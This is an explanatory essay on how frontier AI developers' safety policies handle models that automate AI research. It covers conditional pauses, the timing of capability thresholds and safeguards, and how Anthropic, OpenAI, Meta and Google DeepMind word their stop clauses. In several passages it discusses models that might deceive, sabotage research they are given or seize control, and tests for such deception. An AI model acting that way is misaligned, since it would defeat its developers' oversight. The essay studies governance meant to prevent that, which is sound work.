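# Stopping or continuing with stronger safeguards when AI begins to automate AI research

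## What developers have promised for the point at which AI automates AI research

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, which speeds up the development of better AI. Since September 2023, a number of companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have published policies on what they will do when one of their models reaches that ability. Under most of these policies, work may continue once the company protects the model better against theft and can argue in writing that the model will not pursue goals its makers never intended. People dispute whether that amounts to a promise to stop. The answer depends on how a company decides that a model has the ability, what protection counts as enough, what stops in the meantime, and which exceptions the company has kept.

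### How models do AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of work inside the company, divides building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, running the machines, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, picking the next idea). AI moved into engineering first. Anthropic's staff wrote their code by hand until 2023, then pasted in snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used coding agents, which are models that edit files, run programs and check the results themselves. By May 2026 Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

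Running experiments came next. Anthropic gives each new model the same task: take some code that trains a small AI model and make it run as fast as possible while it still passes the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. (How large the multiple gets depends on how much slack the starting code has, so the comparison between models means more than the number 52.)

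In a more open-ended trial, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

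In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation was by then using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, and people still set the priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

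### Why it could speed up progress, and what holds it back

When AI models do more of the research that produces better models, the process is usually called recursive self-improvement. In its full form, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Semafor, in *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), traced the idea to 1966, when a computing pioneer predicted an "intelligence explosion" from machines that design better machines.

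There are limits to how much AI can accelerate AI research. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, holds that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If agents do four-fifths of the research work ten times faster while the remaining fifth takes people as long as before, the whole takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the old time, a speedup of about 3.6. Even infinitely fast agents could not raise the speedup above five. Anthropic has already encountered this limit, as human review of code became the bottleneck when Claude wrote more of it. OpenAI cites computing power as another limit.

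How much the remaining bottlenecks slow AI research depends on whether models also take over the judgment that people still supply. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful turn. Given only the work up to that point, its best model of November 2025 proposed a better next step than the researcher's 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. On a separate set of moments where the researcher's next step was strong, models proposed a better one only about 20% of the time.

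The companies differ somewhat on how fast AI is now advancing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. OpenAI wrote more cautiously in the same month that agents were meaningfully accelerating research, but that overall progress would probably increase less than the amount of code and the number of experiments.

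### Why research differs from weapons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve published company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six list automated AI research as a separate danger, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Weapons-related harm involves a person misusing the model, so the developer can train the model to refuse, monitor for suspicious requests and withhold the model from the public. These safeguards don't help much with research automation, because the users are the developer's own staff and they want the model to do research. The danger can arise inside the company before any release, without anyone intending harm. METR's main reason for concern is that AI capabilities, including the weapons and hacking abilities covered elsewhere in the policies, might grow or spread faster than people can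 build oversight and safeguards. A company that crosses the research threshold may therefore reach its other thresholds sooner than it planned.

Developers do not always separate the risks of automated AI research from the risks of misuse. Google DeepMind sets separate thresholds for AI research and misuse, yet describes the research danger as "the misuse of models" that can speed up AI progress. Meta treats automated AI research as something that can enhance a model's other abilities, and sets no separate threshold for it. When Anthropic first wrote about "autonomous AI research" in 2023, it said it worried that a model's weights would massively boost a malicious AI programme.

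### The parts of an if-then commitment

A hypothetical developer might promise that if one of its models can do all the work of a junior AI researcher, it will protect that model against theft by foreign spies and explain in writing why the model will not sabotage the research it is given. The developer would also promise not to train a stronger model until it had done both.

This promise is an if-then commitment, a pledge that if a model reaches a stated capability, then stated measures, called safeguards, must be in place. The capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers the safeguards, in this case doing all the work of a junior researcher. The company needs tests to find out whether a model has reached it. This promise requires two safeguards.

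One requirement is weight security. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions or train away its refusals. The other requirement is an affirmative case, a written argument that identifies the risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the developer has reduced them. The developer has to give positive reasons for thinking the model is safe, because failing to find problems is not enough. The last part of the promise, about not training a stronger model, is the stop clause. Much of the later argument arises because a developer could leave this clause out and still have a kind of if-then commitment.

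### Where the form came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, worked out the idea with several parties during 2023 and set it out that September in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A responsible scaling policy, as METR defined it, states what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions deploying or scaling up further would be too dangerous until those protections improve. METR wanted each policy to cover five things:

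- limits, the observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe
- protections, the measures needed to contain the risk
- evaluation, the tests that catch warning signs early
- response, including readiness to pause if protections cannot improve quickly
- accountability, so that outsiders can see whether the company keeps its word

METR discussed AI that could automate AI research in the same passage as AI that could cause human extinction. It said that sufficient protections would be "extraordinarily hard" to have, and suggested that a policy might commit the developer to pause indefinitely until the science had advanced enough. METR also foresaw that careful companies might stop while careless ones continued. It proposed an exception for some scenarios, in which a company that had exhausted other ways to prevent the danger from rivals might keep scaling, provided it told its employees,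 its board and the state authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its article, and Anthropic thanked METR for substantial help. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels used for dangerous pathogens, and committed to pausing scaling or delaying deployment whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called that commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Research automation appeared only in a speculative sketch of a later level, but the sketch already included both conditions that developers attach to research automation today: security strong enough to make theft prohibitively costly even for states, and enough scientific progress to make an "affirmative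 case" that the models would not try to undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe.

At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, Amodei (2023) said each level of Anthropic's policy had "an if-then structure" (*Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). If a system showed certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic would not deploy it or train more powerful models until certain safeguards were in place. Critics and supporters were by then arguing over whether such policies were a weak substitute for a pause or the right way to pause, as *RSPs are pauses done right* argued.

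This kind of promise spread in May 2024, when sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds they set themselves and, in extreme cases, not to develop a model. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the companies, which include Zhipu.ai of China and the large American developers.

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea of if-then commitments, wrote the standard description of them in a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment in September 2024. Its core sentence is "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." Karnofsky added that the developer would, if needed, delay deployment or development so that the mitigations were ready in time. The paper's example is a model that could coach a novice through building a chemical or biological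 weapon. Karnofsky wrote that a company without the required safeguards should not deploy or even store such a model, and so would probably have to pause development as warning signs appeared.

Karnofsky thought these commitments would let companies try out rules that governments could later adopt, and would help developers see which protections they had to finish and by when. Someone who expected dangerous models within a year and someone who expected none for decades could accept the same commitment, since it requires little of a developer unless the capability arrives. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary pledges to hold companies back for long from large commercial opportunities, and wanted regulation to follow, probably with international coordination. The Carnegie Endowment paper also said early pledges could include an "escape clause" for use if a rival ignoring such limits is close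 to building more capable models.

### Three readings of a pledge

Suppose the hypothetical developer's newest model passes the test for a junior researcher. The company's pledge could then be read in three ways. It could require the company to end work on stronger models, whatever safeguards are in place. It could require a conditional pause, in which training stops only if the security or the written argument is unfinished, and resumes when both are done. Or it could let the company continue training while its staff improve the security and draft the argument.

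Outsiders can tell a conditional pause from simply continuing only if the safeguards are late, because work goes on in both cases if everything is ready when the model passes the threshold. METR's 2023 proposal was for a conditional pause, but METR expected the wait to be long and hard to predict, so in practice it might look much like stopping outright. Anthropic's first policy also promised a conditional pause, but a rewritten version (Anthropic, 2026) has since replaced it. OpenAI promises to respond to unacceptable risk "including by slowing or stopping" development or deployment, which can be read in more than one way. Amodei now favours a slowdown, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

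In 2023 the choice between these readings was hypothetical. In July 2026 employees of the leading companies wrote in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The statement had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later had 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They see a real risk that capabilities will advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and they want industry, government and society to have the option of buying time.

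The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. They did not ask for a slowdown or promise one, so headlines such as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstate their request.

They turned to government because, they wrote, every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure bears directly on the pledges, since a conditional pause would require a company whose safeguards are late to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment beneath *Pacing the Frontier* that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* in September that no lab had solved alignment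 and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

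## When a conditional promise leads to a pause

How long a conditional pause would hold up a developer depends on two dates. On one of them, t, the developer declares that a model has crossed the capability threshold. On the other, s, it finishes the last safeguard that its policy requires. Vaniver, in *Vaniver’s thoughts on Anthropic’s RSP* (2023), described these policies in much the same way: capability thresholds start the pause and security thresholds end it. If s falls after t, the developer waits for the time in between. If s falls before t, it carries on working. The length of the pause is therefore

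max(0, s − t)

which means s minus t, or zero when the safeguards are ready first. Only the last safeguard matters, so a company that finishes its security in March and its affirmative case in November waits until November.

This assumes that the company pauses until the safeguards are ready. But its policy may have an exception for when rivals press ahead, or its board may vote to change the policy. If the company uses the exception or changes the policy after a time c, the pause lasts at most c, however late the safeguards are.

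The table below uses made-up dates for the hypothetical developer that promised not to train a stronger model until it had protected the current one against theft and written its affirmative case. No developer writes its pledge as a formula. In every row, the model gains the abilities of a junior researcher on 1 March 2027.

| Case | Threshold declared crossed (t) | Last safeguard ready (s) | Length of the pause |
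|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards ready early | 1 March 2027 | 1 January 2027 | None |
| Safeguards six months late | 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | Six months |
| One safeguard never ready | 1 March 2027 | Never | No end date, or three months if the company invokes an exception on 1 June 2027 |
| Threshold declared a year late | 1 March 2028 | 1 September 2027 | None |
| Standard lowered during the pause | 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2028 under the old standard, 1 April 2027 under the new one | One month |

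An outsider who knows only the declared dates cannot tell a company that has its safeguards ready early from one that declares a year late that it has reached the threshold, because neither stops work. But staff at the company that declared late spent six months, from March to September 2027, using a model that had the dangerous ability and lacked the safeguards.

Each day a company delays declaring that it has reached the threshold shortens the pause by a day, until there is no pause left. The temptation to delay is therefore greatest when the safeguards are hardest to build, because the pause would otherwise be longest.

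A company can also shorten or avoid a pause by lowering its standard. The old standard in the table would have kept the company waiting for eighteen months, but the company dropped it after one month. If it had done so in February 2027, before declaring anything, it would not have paused at all, and it could have truthfully said that it had never broken its policy.

### The case for naming the end of a pause in advance

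Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's 2023 policy, defended conditional pauses that October in *RSPs are pauses done right*. It argues that people who want a pause and not a permanent stop must have some idea of what would end it, and that a policy can state that condition in advance. Hubinger concluded that they should campaign for policies containing the right condition, since companies and governments can act on a specific policy more easily than on a general call to pause. In a later exchange with critics, Hubinger was "not even sure what it would mean" to pause without such a condition.

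Hubinger also argued on political grounds that companies would give up possible future value much more readily than value they already had, so a limit on models that do not exist yet is easier to obtain than a halt today. Hubinger advised anyone who wanted a full stop to use the same kind of policy with thresholds "essentially impossible to meet", which amounts to setting s at never.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed the best-known alternative in an open letter in March 2023. It asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The length of a pause like that is set in advance. If the safeguards take two months, developers wait four months longer than they need to, and if the safeguards take five years, a six-month pause ends four and a half years too soon. A conditional pause has the advantage of adjusting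 to the difficulty of the work.

Hubinger wrote that nobody was willing to defend the six-month proposal, and a commenter replied by defending it. Asked when the pause should end, the commenter granted that the conditions might well resemble those in a responsible scaling policy, but wanted a moratorium until countries had agreed on such policies. The two could have agreed on the conditions for ending a pause, but they disagreed about when to start one. The commenter would have started it immediately, whereas Hubinger would have made the start depend on test results.

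Another objection was that a policy can't state the condition at all. A reader proposed resuming when scientists have a much clearer idea of how to build very capable AI without a large risk of human extinction, but added that nobody could yet turn this into a benchmark. On this view, the condition for ending a pause has to stay vague because the science is still unclear.

Hubinger had partly conceded the point. The essay separates capabilities evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from safety evaluations, which test whether it would try. Hubinger thought developers could run capabilities evaluations reliably, given careful engineering and some extra training to bring out a model's abilities, but that nobody yet knew how to run safety evaluations. In the terms used above, developers could test for t but had no test for s at the level where a model might seize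 control from people.

Hubinger wanted policies to leave that space openly blank until researchers could check whether they understood a model well enough to rule out deception. If researchers never developed such a check, developers would be "blocked on scaling" and would have to move their resources into interpretability, the study of how models work inside. That would be a long pause, but only if nobody filled the blank with an easier test.

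It also depends on c. Hubinger expected governments to make the companies' voluntary policies compulsory, because he thought governments are good at dealing with the last 20% of an industry once 80% has signed up. A reader who returned to the essay in 2025 thought its title was wrong about voluntary policies but roughly right about policies that governments enforce internationally. The formula supports that distinction, because the board of a company subject to a law cannot choose c.

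### Whether an achievable standard is a promise to stop

Much of the argument about Anthropic's first policy took place in comment threads on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, for how long, and what would allow it to continue. Hubinger replied that the policy already stated the conditions. Before it had a model at the next safety level, Anthropic had to make its weights hard for criminals to steal and expensive for states to steal. It also had to define the level after that before training further.

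Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, accepted that these were conditions but saw no realistic situation in which they would stop Anthropic from continuing if it wanted to. He argued that the security requirements were measures Anthropic could carry out whenever it chose to pay for them, and that it was confident it would. Another critic similarly argued that Anthropic could keep its promise to define the next level by publishing a post that described the level and announced an improved version of its current training method.

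A defender of the policy answered that a conditional pause should work this way. A developer that meets the standard early never has to pause, so it has a reason to build the protections as soon as it can. The critic agreed but still thought "commitment to pause" was a misleading name for a promise whose condition is easy to meet. Both were right under the formula. A developer can keep the promise with a pause of zero, and if it expects s to come before t, the promise gives its investors no reason to worry about a stop.

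Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, offered some evidence for the incentive, crediting Anthropic's policy with making its models more resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. This required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and Karnofsky believed the company would not have managed it without the policy. Karnofsky was by then an Anthropic employee with responsibility for the policy, and so had an interest in crediting it, but was also unsure whether the result had been worth the effort. The incentive comes from the embarrassment of missing a public target, so it can work even if nobody believes the company would ever stop.

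Hubinger still argued that the order of events mattered. The security had to come before the model, so a delay in the security could force a pause on its own, although he accepted that this was a fairly weak commitment to pausing. He and Habryka put the question to a prediction market, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments … cause them to pause scaling for at least one month?*, which they would settle together, with five other people available to break a tie. The implied probability fell from an early 35% to 21%, and then to 11% after further trading, which brought it closer to Habryka's view. The market was small and used play money, so these figures reflect little more than the traders' opinions.

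One trader thought Anthropic might well stop for a month or two, make a token improvement and resume, and put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problems at about 5%. Another asked what would happen if the company dropped its 2023 commitments. Habryka answered that changed commitments would count only if they were roughly a stronger version of the old ones.

Anthropic had promised to pause scaling "and/or" delay deployment, and a commenter pointed out that the company could satisfy this by delaying a release while it continued training internally. Hubinger replied that the full policy had separate triggers for training and for deployment. If the commenter's reading were right, the formula would determine only how long customers waited for a model. It would not affect research automation, because Anthropic's staff would still have the model.

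In a comment on *RSPs are pauses done right*, one critic gave an example of a policy that would have been satisfactory. Scaling would halt if a model scored above 20 on a named test of deception, and would resume only once the model scored below 10 on a second, stricter test. Such a policy would set numerical conditions for both the start of the pause (t) and its end (s) before anyone knew when either would come. A defender replied that Anthropic had not written such a policy because nobody knew how to build the tests.

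A second commenter there wanted developers to define the higher safety levels immediately, arguing that if they waited until they were close, people would suspect them of looking for the strongest measures they could achieve without stopping. Hubinger thought that measures of understanding written in 2023 would be easy to game, and that it was better to openly leave them blank. Both worries seem sound. An early standard may test the wrong thing, but waiting lets the developer choose s when it can already see t coming.

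### Whether finishing the safeguards makes the model safe

Siméon Campos, who had worked on AI standards for European and international bodies, objected to the whole design of the AI policies. In other dangerous industries, Campos argued, a company first states how much risk is acceptable and then reduces the risk below that level. American nuclear regulators, for example, expect a reactor design to suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years. The AI policies specify particular abilities and safeguards but give no such figure, so nobody can check whether a model that meets the requirements is safe enough.

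If Campos is right, s is only the date when a company completes its list. Suppose the developer in the table finishes its safeguards six months late, on 1 September 2027, but the risk does not fall to a tolerable level until March 2028. The company has kept its promise in full and still resumed six months too early. In an informal survey of forecasters and safety researchers Campos knew, several put the chance that a model at Anthropic's next level would cause human extinction at more than 1% a year. Campos's complaint was that the companies had published no estimate at all.

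Campos was equally critical of the exception for companies with reckless rivals, which he called the "white knight clause". Every developer thinks it is more responsible than somebody else, so each can justify using the exception. In that case each company sets its own c. Campos acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted a weaker form of the clause than METR proposed.

One defender replied that almost everyone agreed the existing policies were inadequate, and that the question was whether adopting them would make stronger laws easier to pass later. Campos expected them to make such laws harder to pass, because time was short and officials would struggle to tell a strict policy from a lax one. Campos's own remedy also has a problem. If nobody can estimate the risk from a new model with any confidence, a developer cannot show that the risk is below a fixed figure, and so cannot proceed for years.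 People who wanted development to stop would welcome that result, but it makes the proposal much harder to promote as ordinary risk management.

Vaniver had a related worry about testing. Tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot show that it lacks one, and abilities may appear suddenly. A developer also has to store a new model before testing it. If the tests then reveal a dangerous ability, the model is already stored under the weaker security, and halting training will not protect it from theft. A commenter recommended safety buffers, meaning tests set to trigger well before a model is dangerous. Vaniver thought buffers would help, but asked what a company should do if its researchers saw a 10% chance that the next model would cross the threshold.

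Vaniver also feared that a developer might handle the early levels smoothly, conclude that the method was sound, and then rely on it for models that could disempower humanity.

### What the supporters wanted

Critics also questioned the sincerity of the people recommending these policies. Leahy and Gabe (2023) wrote in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* that many people in AI safety privately believed all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but were much louder in supporting responsible scaling policies. Connor Leahy, who led the AI company Conjecture, and Gabe considered this lying because it predictably gave politicians a false idea of what experts thought. They singled out the silence of Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the policies.

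One commenter objected to the word, arguing that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 without being dishonest, as long as they don't hide that they would prefer $20. Another asked whether most staff at the companies really held the belief the essay attributed to them.

That same week, Christiano (2023) wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a lasting, global and well-enforced pause that also covered the production of some computing hardware would reduce risk more than even very good responsible scaling policies. He thought such a pause was unlikely without clearer evidence of danger, and did not want it to be the only option. He was more doubtful about halting large training runs only in the West, since chips would keep accumulating and development might move to countries with looser rules.

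Karnofsky took a similar position a few days later. Karnofsky would have the world pause now and resume only in small steps, pausing again after each one unless the next was clearly safe. This process might take decades. Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers built very advanced AI soon. Karnofsky also disclosed being married to Anthropic's president and having a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

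Karnofsky supported a conditional promise in the hope that people with very different views of the danger would first agree that some evidence would justify stopping, and could then argue about which evidence. Karnofsky also feared a partial pause, such as a ban on large training runs that left researchers free to improve their methods and manufacturers free to build more chips. When the ban ended, progress might be faster than if there had been no ban.

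These statements answer the charge of concealment for Christiano and Karnofsky, at least from late October 2023, but they do not show that the policies would produce the pause both preferred. Karnofsky later wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had been "not a core goal" of the work, which fits poorly with Hubinger's title.

### When a safeguard is hard to build

Habryka's argument assumes that the developer can meet its own standard in time. This is reasonable when the standard requires money and engineers, but not when it requires a scientific discovery. Christiano expected that the security against determined states in Anthropic's sketch of a later level would be extremely difficult to achieve, and that the affirmative case would require new science. If he is right, s could fall years after t, and a developer that kept its promise would have to stop for years.

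Christiano relied on this when he estimated that very good policies could cut the risk from AI tenfold. A commenter found the figure "wild", because a policy might produce a pause of a few years at most, and making AI systems pursue the goals people intend might take far longer. Christiano replied that very good policies would require "a much longer pause" if that problem proved extremely difficult. The commenter then slightly raised their estimate of how much strong regulation would reduce the risk, from a factor of about 1.15 to about 1.25.

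The same exchange showed that the tenfold figure assumed international regulation, with export controls on countries that refused to take part. Christiano did not think voluntary policies could replace this, and METR had written that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. The promise of a long pause when the problem is hard therefore depends on governments imposing such regulation and export controls.

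If s is far off, a developer under a voluntary pledge has an incentive to shift every date it controls. Declaring the threshold crossed would mean pausing for the whole of s − t, so the company has reason to doubt an alarming test result, settle for an easier safeguard, or decide that a rival's progress justifies the exception. A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* predicted in 2023 that when it counted, developers would reinterpret their promises and carry on, with regulators' support, because they were doing everything practical. The commenter suggested that each company publish one policy for acting alone and a stricter one for acting with its rivals. Hubinger shared the concern but believed that antitrust law was an obstacle to companies agreeing on the stricter policy.

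In 2026 Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that, within two years, there would be models whose weights needed protection against states. Karnofsky himself saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or making an equally large sacrifice, and felt that this prospect had put pressure on the company's risk assessments. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026) that Anthropic's old policy contained a commitment to pause. The company rewrote the policy before declaring that the relevant research threshold had been crossed, so the pause never began.

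## What the written policies say about stopping

A stop clause is usually a sentence or two long, and OpenAI's is a single entry in a table. How much a clause requires depends on small differences in wording, such as whether the company has to finish a safeguard or only decide what it should be. The companies also revise their policies often, so a clause that critics quote may no longer apply.

### Late safeguards and impossible ones

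Shortly before its 2023 AI Safety Summit, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which describes good practice for companies that develop frontier models. It says companies should set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause development or deployment "if those mitigations are not in place".

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 contain a stronger promise for extreme cases. Each company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. This does not bind a company that expects to finish its security in six months, because the company can say that it will be able to apply the mitigation. The preceding sentence in the commitments covers that company more loosely, saying that companies should have processes under which they develop a model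 further only if they judge that the remaining risks would stay below the thresholds.

Neither sentence mentions AI research, so a company that set no threshold for research automation promised nothing about it in Seoul.

Meta's 2025 framework uses similar wording. METR's comparison of twelve company policies quotes Meta's promise for a model that reaches the critical risk threshold: if it "cannot be mitigated, we will stop development". The promise is explicit, but it takes effect only once Meta has concluded that mitigation is impossible. Under this clause, a developer would have to stop if one of its safeguards would never be ready, but might not have to if its safeguards were six months late.

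Anthropic and OpenAI wrote clauses that can apply when safeguards are merely late.

### What has to stop

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had two thresholds for AI research. At AI R&D-4, where a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic required an affirmative case and its AI safety level 3 (ASL-3) security standard, which is meant to protect the weights against most attackers other than states. At AI R&D-5, where a model can dramatically accelerate AI progress, Anthropic required at least enough security to protect the weights against states, and expected to require an affirmative case too.

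Section 6.2 of the policy covered cases where a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately. The company would first look for interim measures that gave the same level of assurance as the ASL-3 standard but could be faster or simpler to build. Anthropic's example for security was to store the model's weights on an isolated, single-purpose network that met the standard by itself. For a model already in public use, the company might block some responses or switch to a weaker model for certain subjects. If several measures were safe enough, Anthropic would choose the ones that disrupted customers least.

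If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights. Deleting a finished model would be a much greater loss than delaying one. Anthropic thought such restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

In the last part of section 6.2, Anthropic promised not to train any model that matched or exceeded the one needing ASL-3 security. It would compare the models by effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method. If a model in training reached that level, the company would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" and had established that the standard was sufficient for the new model.

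On a literal reading of the policy, interim measures would not have ended this pause. They would have let Anthropic keep the model it already had, but it could not have proceeded with the next model until it met the security standard itself. The promise also applied to AI research, because AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, as the first weapons threshold did. This was the kind of conditional pause Hubinger had defended in 2023.

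The clause would not, however, have made Anthropic wait for the affirmative case about misalignment, which neither the clause nor its footnote mentions. In the footnote, Anthropic called ASL-3 security "alone sufficient to continue training", whether or not it had also met the standard for deployment. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic wrote more broadly that it would "restrict model deployment and further scaling" if it could not show that it had met the required safeguards. For AI R&D-4, those safeguards included the affirmative case, so employees could have cited this sentence to argue for waiting or the footnote to argue for continuing.

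The clause also did little to limit internal use. Anthropic's deployment standards covered employees as well as customers, but AI R&D-4 did not require a deployment standard. Staff could have kept using an automated researcher under interim security while colleagues wrote the affirmative case. Anthropic would have had to delete the model to take it away from them under section 6.2.

Section 6.2 referred to ASL-3 throughout, so it did not directly cover AI R&D-5 and its stricter security. More generally, Anthropic promised to identify and describe the safeguards for any threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. The policy also opened with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. These commitments ruled out training an AI R&D-5 model without preparation, but they did not specify what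 Anthropic would do if it found that it already had one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels for AI research, a category it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, and Critical when it can fully automate AI research.

For self-improvement at the High level, OpenAI's framework requires only that the company's security controls meet its High standard. OpenAI does not promise to stop training at this level or to limit how its staff use the model. The framework is stricter about hacking, and requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cybersecurity ability. This difference is odd because a model speeds up AI research mainly through internal deployment.

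OpenAI may close part of this gap with a report on misalignment safeguards, which it lists as a potential response when a model at High in any category could also carry out a long harmful plan without human direction. OpenAI explains the light requirement at High by describing that level as an early milestone, by which the company should have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical.

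The entry for the Critical threshold requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The entry does not define "development", which could mean further training of the model that reached the threshold or all work on stronger models. It also does not specify whether staff may use the model for research during the halt. Other parts of the framework apply to powerful agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, and require safeguards during the development of a Critical model even if the company never releases it. OpenAI could therefore keep using such a model internally if it judged those safeguards adequate.

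The entry for cybersecurity is almost identical, so OpenAI's actions there give some evidence of how it understands the instruction. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI designated its Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level in any category. It had delayed parts of Astra's development over the preceding weeks while smaller-scale work continued. OpenAI evidently does not think that a model at this level requires everything to stop.

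OpenAI announced the designation (t in the formula for a conditional pause) on the same day as its conclusion that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release (s). It had already determined on 7 August that Astra might have Critical abilities, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and it added safeguards during the wait. OpenAI had therefore done the work of a pause before it made the formal declaration that would have required one.

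### What ends the halt

Taken alone, OpenAI's instruction requires a halt only until the company has "specified" what a Critical standard would demand. Writing down that a model's weights must be safe from foreign intelligence services might take a few weeks, but building such security could take years.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had a stricter rule. As METR quotes it, OpenAI would score each model's risk after applying safeguards, and "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'high' or below" could be developed further. OpenAI could not have continued developing a model scored Critical until safeguards lowered its score to "high" or below.

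Other passages in the current version require OpenAI to reduce the risks of a Critical model sufficiently during development, so a company following the whole document could not publish a standard and then ignore it while training. On this reading, development halts until the standard exists and then continues only under safeguards that meet it. But the instruction to halt applies only before the standard exists, so readers have to infer what would happen if the safeguards were late after that.

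Fortune's news report *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (July 2026) describes the cybersecurity version of the clause as a pledge to pause development until OpenAI "could figure out better control systems". This outside reading is close to the text, because figuring out a control system is not the same as having one in operation.

Anthropic's clause was firmer about resuming, since it allowed training to resume only after the company had implemented the security standard and established that it was sufficient. The Seoul sentence and Meta's clause include no condition for resuming. They apply when no adequate mitigation exists, so presumably the promise would lapse if the company later found one.

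The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework was the most tentative. If a model set off one of the company's alerts and the available mitigations might not be enough, the company's response plan might include pausing deployment or further development until it could apply adequate ones. That condition for restarting is reasonably demanding, but Google DeepMind did not promise to pause and could choose a different response without violating the framework.

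OpenAI's policy also lets it lower its own requirements for a kind of ability if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities of that kind and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering the requirements will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

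These conditions are stricter than the "white knight clause" that Campos criticised, since it is not enough for OpenAI to think itself more responsible than others. They also make the exception depend on something a rival has already done, not on a suspicion that it may be ahead. But it is easy to be more protective than a careless rival. The exception also covers Critical abilities, so if OpenAI had halted for lack of a standard, it could in principle use the exception to lower that standard, which would bring s forward in the earlier formula.

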